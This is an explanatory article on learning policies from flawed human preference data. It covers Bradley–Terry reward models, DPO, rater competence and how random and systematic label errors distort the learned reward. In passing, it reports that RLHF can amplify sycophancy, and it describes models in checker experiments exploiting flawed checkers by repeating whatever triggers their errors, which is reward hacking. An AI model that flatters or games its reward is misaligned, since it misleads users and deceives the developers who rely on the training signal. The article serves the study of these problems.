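# Learning policies from flawed preference data: how rater competence shapes what the policy optimises

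## How a policy is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good output but people can recognise one, as with a clear explanation or a tactful reply. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, sees two outputs and picks the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output that raters picked. The method depends heavily on the raters, some of whom choose carelessly, have a mistaken idea of what makes an output good, or see only poor options. How much these problems affect the trained system depends on the steps that turn comparisons into behaviour.

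Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), published in 2025, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward function, which gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. RLHF once made up most of the training that followed a model's initial training on text. It is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Comparisons remain the main tool for qualities that no program can check.

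### Preference data

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two outputs and the rater's choice. Some labelling screens also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two outputs before training. They collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

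A choice is only relative. The chosen output beat the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

As a running example, suppose two features of an answer matter, whether it is correct and whether it is polished. The developer cares mostly about correctness, so the developer's standard, or true reward, gives correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 0.5, written θ = (2, 0.5). An answer's true reward is the sum of the weights for the features it has.

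| Answer | Correct | Polished | True reward | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 2 | yes |
| B | no | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| C | yes | yes | 2.5 | no |

C is the best answer, but no rater ever saw it.

### Fitting a reward to the choices

To get from scores to choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each output a score r and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

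P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A's true reward exceeds B's by 1.5, so a rater who knows θ and chooses according to this formula picks A 82% of the time.

Developers run the formula backwards: they have the choices and want the scores. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, selects the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Say the dataset holds 100 comparisons of A with B, and A won 82 of them. For a candidate gap d, the logarithm of the probability of that record is

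82 × ln σ(d) + 18 × ln σ(−d)

This expression peaks where σ(d) = 0.82, so d is about 1.5. The fit recovers the true gap from many individually unreliable choices.

A language model can produce too many texts to list in a table of scores, so developers train a second network to score them. They typically take a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, which is the same maximum-likelihood calculation in another form. The resulting function is the learned reward. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes lead the network to fit quirks of individual examples.

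The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so the learned reward cannot be used to distinguish a choice between two excellent answers from a choice between two bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) follows common practice in assuming that some hidden reward generated the raters' choices, and the fitted reward is an estimate of it. The mathematics does not require this hidden reward to be the one the developer has in mind.

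### From the learned reward to a policy

A policy is the rule that produces outputs. For a language model it amounts to a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. Training could in principle push all the probability onto the answer with the highest learned reward. That would be risky, since the learned reward is accurate only for outputs like those it came from. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for holding the policy near its starting point, along with the wish to keep some variety in the answers. Developers therefore maximise

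average learned reward − (1/κ) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting probability, averaged over outputs of the new policy. Increasing the optimisation strength κ weakens the penalty, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point in order to increase reward.

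This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy. Multiplying the objective by −κ gives a quantity to minimise, the average of ln(π/π₀) − κr. With κr moved inside the logarithm, the quantity becomes, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀ × exp(κr). A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

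π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(κ × r(y)) / Z

where y is an output and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the example has only outputs A and B, and the starting policy gives them equal chances. With the learned gap of 1.5, the trained policy produces A 82% of the time at κ = 1, 95% at κ = 2 and more than 99% at κ = 4. The same gap in score can therefore produce a mild preference or near certainty, depending on how hard the developer trains. Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, an output that the starting policy could never produce still has zero probability after training, however well it scores.

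Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training through this formula, and they are open about its status as an idealisation. Real training algorithms approach it when they run for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. They also treat a cheaper method in the same terms. In best-of-N sampling, the developer leaves the model untouched, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so that N plays the part of κ. (The notation in this literature is a trap. Shapira and colleagues write β for κ, Rafailov and colleagues write β for 1/κ, and work on raters uses β for something else again.)

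Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same policy without a separate reward network. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/κ) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. The probability of each recorded choice then depends only on the policy and the starting policy, and developers can fit the policy directly to the choices by maximum likelihood. In the example with κ = 1, a policy that has raised A from 50% to 82% and lowered B from 50% to 18% implies a reward gap of about 1.5, as before. DPO is much simpler to run, and developers have used it in many prominent models, including Meta's Llama 3. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as the older method on models of up to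 6 billion parameters. Lambert, drawing on several later comparisons, judges it slightly worse. One suspected cause is that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one, which may shift probability towards outputs that nobody compared. DPO uses the same comparisons and the same model of how raters choose, so doubts about the raters apply to it equally.

### Bandits, trajectories and regret

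Much of the theory about flawed raters comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a noisy reward, and the pick does not affect the situation in the next round. Ordinary RLHF fits this description because each whole answer counts as a single action with one score, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear bandit, where each action is a list of features and its expected reward is the sum of those features weighted by θ. The A/B/C example is a linear bandit with three actions.

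This setup does not fit tasks in which each step changes what comes next, such as a long conversation or a robot moving about a room. The full sequence of situations and actions in such a task is called a trajectory. Raters can compare whole trajectories, and Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, show that the Bradley–Terry model carries over with little change if the features of the individual steps are added up. Learning is harder, though, because the learner has to work out how actions change the situation as well as what the rewards are, and a single choice between two long conversations does not show which step decided it.

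Researchers judge a learner by its regret, which *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as the gap between the learner's expected total reward and that of the best policy. Regret is measured with the true reward, so a policy can score highly on the learned reward and still have high regret. Cumulative regret sums the gap over the whole course of learning, whereas simple regret counts only the gap for the final policy.

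Cumulative regret and simple regret can rank learners differently. Suppose a learner can produce any of the three answers. It tries B ten times, losing 2 each time against C, then A twenty times, losing 0.5 each time, and produces C from then on. Its cumulative regret stops at 30 and its simple regret is zero. Another learner produces A from the first round. After 30 rounds it has lost only 15 and looks better, but it keeps losing 0.5 per round forever. Cumulative regret is the natural measure when real users receive every trial answer. In their work on trajectories, Agnihotri and colleagues prefer simple regret for RLHF, arguing that people mostly evaluate the finished system and care less about how it behaved while learning.

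### Offline data and online feedback

The second learner in that example would do better if somebody judged an instance of C. Whether this can happen depends on when developers collect judgements. Offline data are comparisons they collect before learning starts. Online feedback is judgements they request during learning, on outputs the current policy has just produced. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most RLHF systems as offline, because developers gather comparisons once, from fixed policies, and fit the reward to those comparisons. In the online version, they collect comparisons, refit the reward, improve the policy and repeat. They must also decide which outputs are worth a rater's time, and choosing outputs because the judgement would be informative is called exploration.

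Commercial practice often falls between the two. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data supplier, worth about $500,000, under which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Developers collect data in batches because comparisons of outputs from the model in training, or a closely related model, tend to be more useful than comparisons of unrelated models' outputs.

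Fully online human feedback is expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) note that the judge in the online phase is often a reward model trained earlier on offline comparisons. Their set-up combines offline comparisons with online numerical scores. A score carries more information than a choice, but choices are less noisy and easier to pool across raters. The 2025 paper on trajectories uses comparisons in both phases.

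### A rater with the wrong weights

So far the rater in the example has known θ. A second rater judges by the weights ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), their own estimate of what makes an answer good, which count polish three times as much as correctness. This is plausible, since Lambert lists length and formatting among the things that sway raters in real datasets. Under ϑ, the correct but plain answer A scores 0.5 and the wrong but polished answer B scores 1.5.

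Both papers by Agnihotri and colleagues describe such a rater with the Bradley–Terry model, replacing the true weights with ϑ and multiplying the gap by β, the rater's deliberateness, which expresses how reliably the rater picks whichever output scores higher by the rater's own estimate:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β × (1.5 − 0.5))

At β = 1 this rater prefers B 73% of the time. An equally deliberate rater who knew θ would prefer A 82% of the time. Their records look similar, since each favours one answer in most comparisons and the other in the rest, and the data don't show that choosing B is a mistake. Answer C scores highest for both raters, at 2.5 by θ and 2 by ϑ, but no comparison in the data includes it. The developer wants a policy that does well by θ but has only the choices of a rater who went by ϑ.

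## What it means for a rater to be competent

The harm this does depends on how far ϑ is from θ and how firmly the rater acts on ϑ. In both of their papers, Agnihotri and colleagues represent each of these with its own number and call the pair the rater's competence.

### Knowledgeability and deliberateness

The rater starts with an estimate of the true weights. It comes from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on θ:

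ϑ ~ N(θ, I/λ²)

The matrix I is the identity, so each weight has an independent error with variance 1/λ². A typical error has size 1/λ, so a larger λ (the rater's knowledgeability) brings the estimate closer to θ. The rater uses the same estimate for every comparison. Each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula as before, with the scores computed from the estimate ϑ and the gap between them multiplied by the deliberateness β.

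Chance enters when the rater forms an idea of quality and again at each comparison. If the same rater makes another thousand comparisons, chance affects each one afresh, but the rater's idea of quality stays the same.

In the running example, a rater with λ = 1 typically misjudges each weight by about 1, which is a large error when the true weights are 2 and 0.5. Such a rater has a 14% chance of forming an estimate that ranks the wrong but polished answer B above the correct but plain answer A, compared with 30% at λ = 0.5 and 2% at λ = 2. About a fifth of raters with λ = 1 would have estimates at least as far from θ as that of the example's mistaken rater, ϑ = (0.5, 1.5). At λ = 2, fewer than one in 600 would.

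A rater is an expert only if both β and λ are high. At β = 0, the rater picks between the two outputs at random, whatever they know. As β approaches infinity, the rater always picks the output that scores higher by their own estimate, however small the gap. As λ approaches infinity, the estimate ϑ approaches θ, and as λ approaches zero, ϑ carries almost no information about θ.

β stands for things like a rater's attention, time and care. Somebody who skims two long answers at the end of a shift has a low β even if they know the subject well. Knowledgeability, λ, covers both subject knowledge and a correct understanding of what the developer wants. A very careful rater can still have a low λ if, for example, they cannot follow a proof and so judge it by how neatly it is laid out.

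*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like AI answers that draw on stored personal details, also tested how reliable people's choices are. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs had been equally hard, this would mean people picked their favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough, because participants could also call the two answers about the same. They repeated 74% of the 46 choices where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. A single fixed β already predicts a difference in this direction, because a wider gap between scores makes the choice more reliable. The samples are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

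The definition centres the bell curve on θ, which assumes that different raters err in different directions and that the average estimate of a large enough pool would be close to the truth. But real raters may share a bias, such as a liking for long answers. *ABC-Align* (2026) models such a bias more directly in a simulation. Its human labels come from the true weights plus random noise, while an AI "teacher" labels without added noise, using weights that contain a bias of a chosen size.

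### Why a consistency check can pick the wrong rater

Competence isn't a single scale from bad to good, as the table below shows. The table gives four raters' choices between A and B, and how often each would make the same choice if asked twice. A rater who picks A with probability p repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Rater | Picks A, the better answer | Same choice when asked twice |
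|---|---|---|
| Knows θ, β = 5 | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| Knows θ, β = 0.2 | 57% | 51% |
| Judges by ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), β = 5 | 1% | 99% |
| Judges by ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), β = 0.2 | 45% | 50% |

A developer who keeps the more consistent of two raters can end up with the worse one. Suppose the choice is between the hesitant rater who knows θ (β = 0.2) and the deliberate rater who is mistaken (β = 5), and the developer asks both some earlier questions again. The hesitant rater repeats a choice 51% of the time, about as often as if they were guessing. The mistaken rater repeats 99% of choices, but also picks the wrong answer 99% of the time.

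The mistaken rater does better on some comparisons, though. Answers A and C are both correct and differ only in polish, which both raters count in an answer's favour. The mistaken rater picks the better answer, C, more than 99% of the time, while the hesitant rater picks it only 52% of the time. Which rater is more useful depends on the comparisons the developer needs.

In one step of their 2025 analysis, Agnihotri and colleagues say a rater errs when it chooses the output that it estimates has the lower score. This definition doesn't count mistakes in the estimates themselves. By this definition, the mistaken rater errs on less than 1% of comparisons of A with B.

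AI judges can also repeat their scores almost perfectly and still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people, whose own scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Both models also scored too generously, by about 23 and 10 points. Uniform generosity would cancel out when comparing answers, but the weak correlation would still do harm. These are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well stronger judges do.

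Raters can be consistent but mistaken because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their reading faithfully and pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues still recommend the checks, estimating that repeating 5% of the questions in a $5,000 labelling job costs only $250. The checks help catch people who click at random, so a developer can use them to learn something about β. Learning about λ requires information from outside the rater, such as questions with known answers.

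### Competence by whose standard?

Knowledgeability measures the distance between a rater's weights and the true weights, so it is meaningful only if true weights exist. They plainly do when the question is the correct dose of a medicine, but this is much less clear when the question is whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy.

The answer depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

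- **Extension.** Raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. The developers wrote the standard and can overrule any rater who departs from it.
- **Evidence.** Raters help developers find something out, which may be a fact or may be what a community thinks, for example about which words are offensive.
- **Authority.** Raters act as a representative sample of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature", and their decision settles the matter.

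Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT mainly under extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against a prospective rater. That amounts to selecting raters for high λ, with θ set to the developers' views.

The best reply to the objection is that θ is the standard the developer wants met, which need not be an objective truth about value. Under extension or evidence, there is such a standard. Agnihotri and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with a second reading of λ, in which a model that has learned from the general public's comparisons must adapt to one user. Then θ is the user's taste, ϑ is the public's, and λ expresses how closely the two tend to agree. If the user wants plain, correct answers and the public prefers polish, the numbers could be exactly those of the A/B example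 without anyone having made a mistake. A low λ would just mean that this user is unusual. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* goes further by making its participants' own taste the standard. They had asked ChatGPT the questions themselves, and said which answer they would prefer to receive.

The reply does not work for authority. If the raters' decision is what makes an answer acceptable, no independent standard could show them to be wrong. A developer could define θ as what the whole population would choose, but then the raters would be supplying evidence about the population again. Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat raters as stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with the developers or with one another. Removing them for low λ would be the same kind of mistake. Checking β still seems reasonable, because a careless vote doesn't express anybody's view.

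Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Raters provide evidence about a fact when they check a dose, and about a community's standards when they judge offensiveness. They can follow the developers' taste when they judge the assistant's tone. Authority fits best for political controversies. λ then has a clear meaning for some qualities and none for others, so a single figure for a rater's overall knowledgeability would mix the two kinds. Coyne also points out that InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to go by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Two raters who settle that question differently can disagree even if each is competent by the standard they chose.

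### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may not express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with chatbots. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% of these to be non-attitudes and 32% to be opinions the rater had formed on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers sorted those cases by their own reading of each exchange.

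In their most striking result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests in a dataset of harm judgements. The dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so opinions differ more than they would on a typical set.

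This finding is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing the spread of a person's scores across all the requests on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread in random sets of requests that the same person had rated. They did not repeat questions. They then split the raters at the median for consistency and repeatedly drew panels of five, with a majority deciding whether a request scored above or below 50. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures, so removing the less consistent half changed about one verdict in nine.

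The measure is also questionable because it may classify a careful rater as inconsistent. The requests range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests on the same theme will have a wide spread of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

The β and λ model arguably already covers people without opinions. A rater with no view on a pair either has β near zero or gives both answers the same score, and in both cases the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can often treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that real raters' inconsistency skews their answers in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than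 the other half, which pure noise around a shared average would not produce. This objection is fair, though the 0-to-100 scale may explain some of the gap, since random answers average about 50 and so pull down the scores of requests that most people consider dangerous.

Cases are harder when a rater has no opinion and something irrelevant determines the rating instead. One person rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although they differed only in their technical wording. The model can represent this as a mistaken opinion if wording is one of the features, because ϑ can then give weight to a feature that has zero weight in θ. But somebody has to think of the feature first. Letting raters answer "cannot judge", as Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, would avoid some of the problem because raters would not be forced to choose.

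### When competence changes

β and λ are fixed for each rater across all questions, but people are better at some questions than others. In the harm data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between people (variances of 0.036 and 0.008). Age, education and political views predicted almost none of the inconsistency. This suggests that developers will gain little by searching for a reliable type of person.

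The Bradley–Terry formula allows for some of this variation, since the same rater's choices are less consistent when two answers score nearly alike. But it cannot represent a doctor who knows about drug doses and not about tax law, because λ is the same for every weight. In theory, this is fairly easy to fix by giving each feature or subject its own λ.

People also change from hour to hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the reward in the formula depend on the rater's state s, such as calm or distressed:

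P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A in state s) − r(B in state s))

The preference data then reflect an average over the states in which people worked. The effects of these states fade as the data grow if the states vary independently around a stable judgement, but not if some condition keeps pushing choices the same way. Suppose raters make a fifth of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The preference for that kind of answer then rises by 3 points across the whole dataset, however large it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distressed raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and nobody has shown the effect in people who compare AI outputs.

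The running example shows how assuming fixed parameters could hide such a change. Suppose a rater with β = 1 judges by θ when rested and picks A 82% of the time. When tired, the same person goes by polish, with ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), and picks A 27% of the time. If they are tired for a fifth of the comparisons, they pick A 71% of the time overall. A rater who always knows θ and has a β of about 0.6 would produce the same figure, so a developer who assumes fixed parameters could mistake the tired rater's wrong idea of quality for noise in their choices.

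The best reply is to treat one person as several raters. Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) note that their method extends easily to multiple raters, each with their own β and λ, and the mathematics doesn't require these to be different people. A developer could fit separate values for the same rater's morning and evening judgements, or for medical and legal questions. This leaves fewer comparisons for each estimate, and the developer has to know where to divide the data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps, but rater identities are less reliable, and records of workload or recent exposure to disturbing material are usually missing.

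Splitting raters up also doesn't help much when a whole workforce is under the same strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Adding many more raters would not remove the shift in judgement they share. The β and λ model cannot represent this shift, because it draws every rater's estimate from a distribution centred on θ.

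## Random errors and consistent errors in ratings

A rater can pick the worse answer by accident or because they value the wrong thing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. A checker's error is random if, given the correct verdict, it depends on neither the question nor the answer, and systematic if it depends on either. Likewise, when raters compare two outputs, random errors are unrelated to the outputs' features, while a consistent error recurs whenever the outputs differ in a feature that the rater over- or undervalues. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can therefore produce very different learned rewards.

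### Random flips shrink the gap

In the simplest model of random error, every choice has the same chance ε of ending up the wrong way round in the data. If raters would otherwise prefer A with probability p, the data show A winning at the rate

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

In the running example p is 0.82, so with ε = 0.2 the observed rate q is 0.69. Subtracting ½ from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the preference keeps its direction as long as ε is below ½. When ε is ½, the labels carry no information.

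*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the reward gap that DPO learns from such data as ln(q/(1 − q)). For A and B, the gap falls from 1.5 to 0.81, so the learned reward still favours A, but less strongly. More data makes this result more reliable, because the chance that most comparisons favour B falls from 9% after 11 comparisons to about 3 in 100,000 after 101.

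Flips compress wide gaps the most, whereas a low β shrinks every gap by the same factor. Flips are as likely on easy comparisons as on hard ones, so they cap the observed rate. At ε = 0.2, no learned gap can exceed 1.39.

| True gap | Learned gap, β = 0.5 | Learned gap, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.36 |

This uneven compression can change the order of answers, even though it never reverses a pair that raters compare directly. Suppose answers D, E, F and G have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and raters compare only D with G, E with F, and F with G. With 20% flips, the fit puts D 1.36 above G, F 0.99 above G, and E 0.99 above F. E therefore ends up 1.97 above G and overtakes D. Collecting more comparisons of the same pairs will not fix the order, even though no rater has a mistaken idea of quality.

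Random flips can change the ranking when raters compare some pairs more often than others. If raters compared every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank the answers by their number of wins. Flips change every answer's expected win rate by the same formula, so the ranking would stay the same. Real datasets are rarely this balanced. A reward network that scores answers by shared features still gets some of the same protection, because it links answers that nobody compared directly.

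### Consistent errors change the sign

The mistaken rater from the running example, who overvalues polish, picks A only 27% of the time at β = 1. The fit gives A a score 1 below B's, when it should be 1.5 above. More data makes the wrong ranking more likely. The chance that most comparisons favour A by luck is 5% after 11 comparisons and less than one in a million after 101. The learned gap also becomes more wrong if the same rater is more deliberate, reaching −5 at β = 5.

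A developer can tell little from the share of wrong labels about whether the errors are random or consistent. In the *ABC-Align* simulation, the biased teacher judges by 20 features, and its weights differ from the true weights by a bias in a random direction. If the bias is as large as the true weights and at right angles to them, the teacher mislabels a quarter of all pairs. Flipping a quarter of the correct labels at random gives the same error rate, but the labels for each kind of pair still favour the better answer by three to one. With enough data, the fitted weights then point in the same direction as the true weights. The biased teacher's errors all fall on the same kinds of pair, and a perfect fit to its labels reproduces its biased weights.

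Experiments with automatic checkers show a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But when Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic problems accept any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

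There are exceptions in both directions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped at random. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers in one format, this only slowed training, because the model learned to use another format. This evidence is also indirect, because a checker keeps scoring new outputs during training, which lets the model find and repeat whatever triggers the error. Offline comparisons are fixed, so their errors do damage first through the learned reward.

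### Flipping labels by length

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compare the two kinds of error on preference data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They flipped labels at random in one set of runs, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by reply length, creating a bias towards shorter replies. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each trained model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

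| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

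DPO lost more accuracy when 10% of labels were flipped by length than when 40% were flipped at random. The flips by length may do more harm because they add a preference for brevity to the data. Suppose the longer reply originally wins half of all comparisons. Flipping 10% of all labels from the longer reply to the shorter makes the shorter reply win 60%. The same number of random flips would leave the split at 50–50, because flips in opposite directions cancel.

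DPO scored higher at 20% flips than at 10% in both settings, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The gap between 57.0% at 40% random flips and 51.7% at 10% length-dependent flips is larger. The other two methods also did worse with length-dependent flips than with random ones at every rate.

Dr.DPO, like GAPO, is meant to withstand noise. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels already fit the model's current ranking, which helps against random flips. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to response length, Dr.DPO did worse than DPO and fell below chance. A likely explanation is that the model learns the length bias early because it is an easy pattern, and Dr.DPO then gives less weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

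Cho and colleagues propose GAPO, which tests how fragile each preference is by nudging the model in the direction that most reduces the average margin between chosen and rejected replies. It gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply. GAPO did best in nearly every setting but only tied with DPO at 40% length-dependent flips. Its weights separate flipped labels from correct ones only roughly. In a run with 20% random flips, 30% of labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 17% in the fifth with the highest weights.

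### Why shifted ratings did little harm

Another study, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. The researchers found that reward models withstood what they call systematic shifts far better than random noise. They used ratings on a seven-level scale, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their model learns the cut-off points between levels along with the reward, so they did not have to assume how large a difference "slightly better" represents.

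They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these ratings and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where one answer is known to be better. It averaged 0.843 with clean labels and 0.846 with every label shifted by one level. Replacing labels with random levels did much more harm. The score fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them.

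The results are compatible because the shifts never reverse a preference. A label of +2 becomes +1 or +3, and a label of +1 becomes a tie or +2. Both directions are equally likely, so despite the name, these are small random errors that tend to cancel out. Random replacement can reverse a clear preference, because three of the seven levels have the opposite sign. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties.

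A consistent shift could be harmless too. If a rater overstates the strength of every preference by one level, the order of the answers stays the same and the learned cut-offs can absorb the change. But if each shift had favoured the longer answer, the labels would have contained a preference for length that moving the cut-offs could not have removed. The length-dependent flips in the Pythia experiment were also errors tied to a feature, and they reversed preferences outright.

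### Correcting for a known flip rate

When errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the training loss can be corrected exactly. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for DPO and shows that the method also works for a separate reward model. The ordinary loss when the data show w beating l is L(w, l) = −ln σ(r(w) − r(l)). The corrected loss is a combination aL(w, l) + bL(l, w), with a and b chosen so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label.

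Suppose w is the correct winner. With probability 1 − ε the record is right and contributes aL(w, l) + bL(l, w). With probability ε it is reversed and contributes aL(l, w) + bL(w, l). The average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(w, l) + [εa + (1 − ε)b] L(l, w)

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving these two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

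[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, each record counts 1.33 times for its stated winner and −0.33 times for its stated loser. If A won 692 of 1,000 comparisons with B, the corrected count for A is 692 × 1.33 − 308 × 0.33, which is 820 with unrounded weights, and the corrected count for B is 180. The fit therefore recovers the original 82%.

The correction needs more data because it gives individual errors a larger weight and cancels them only on average. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are. Their guarantee also requires data that cover the relevant features well.

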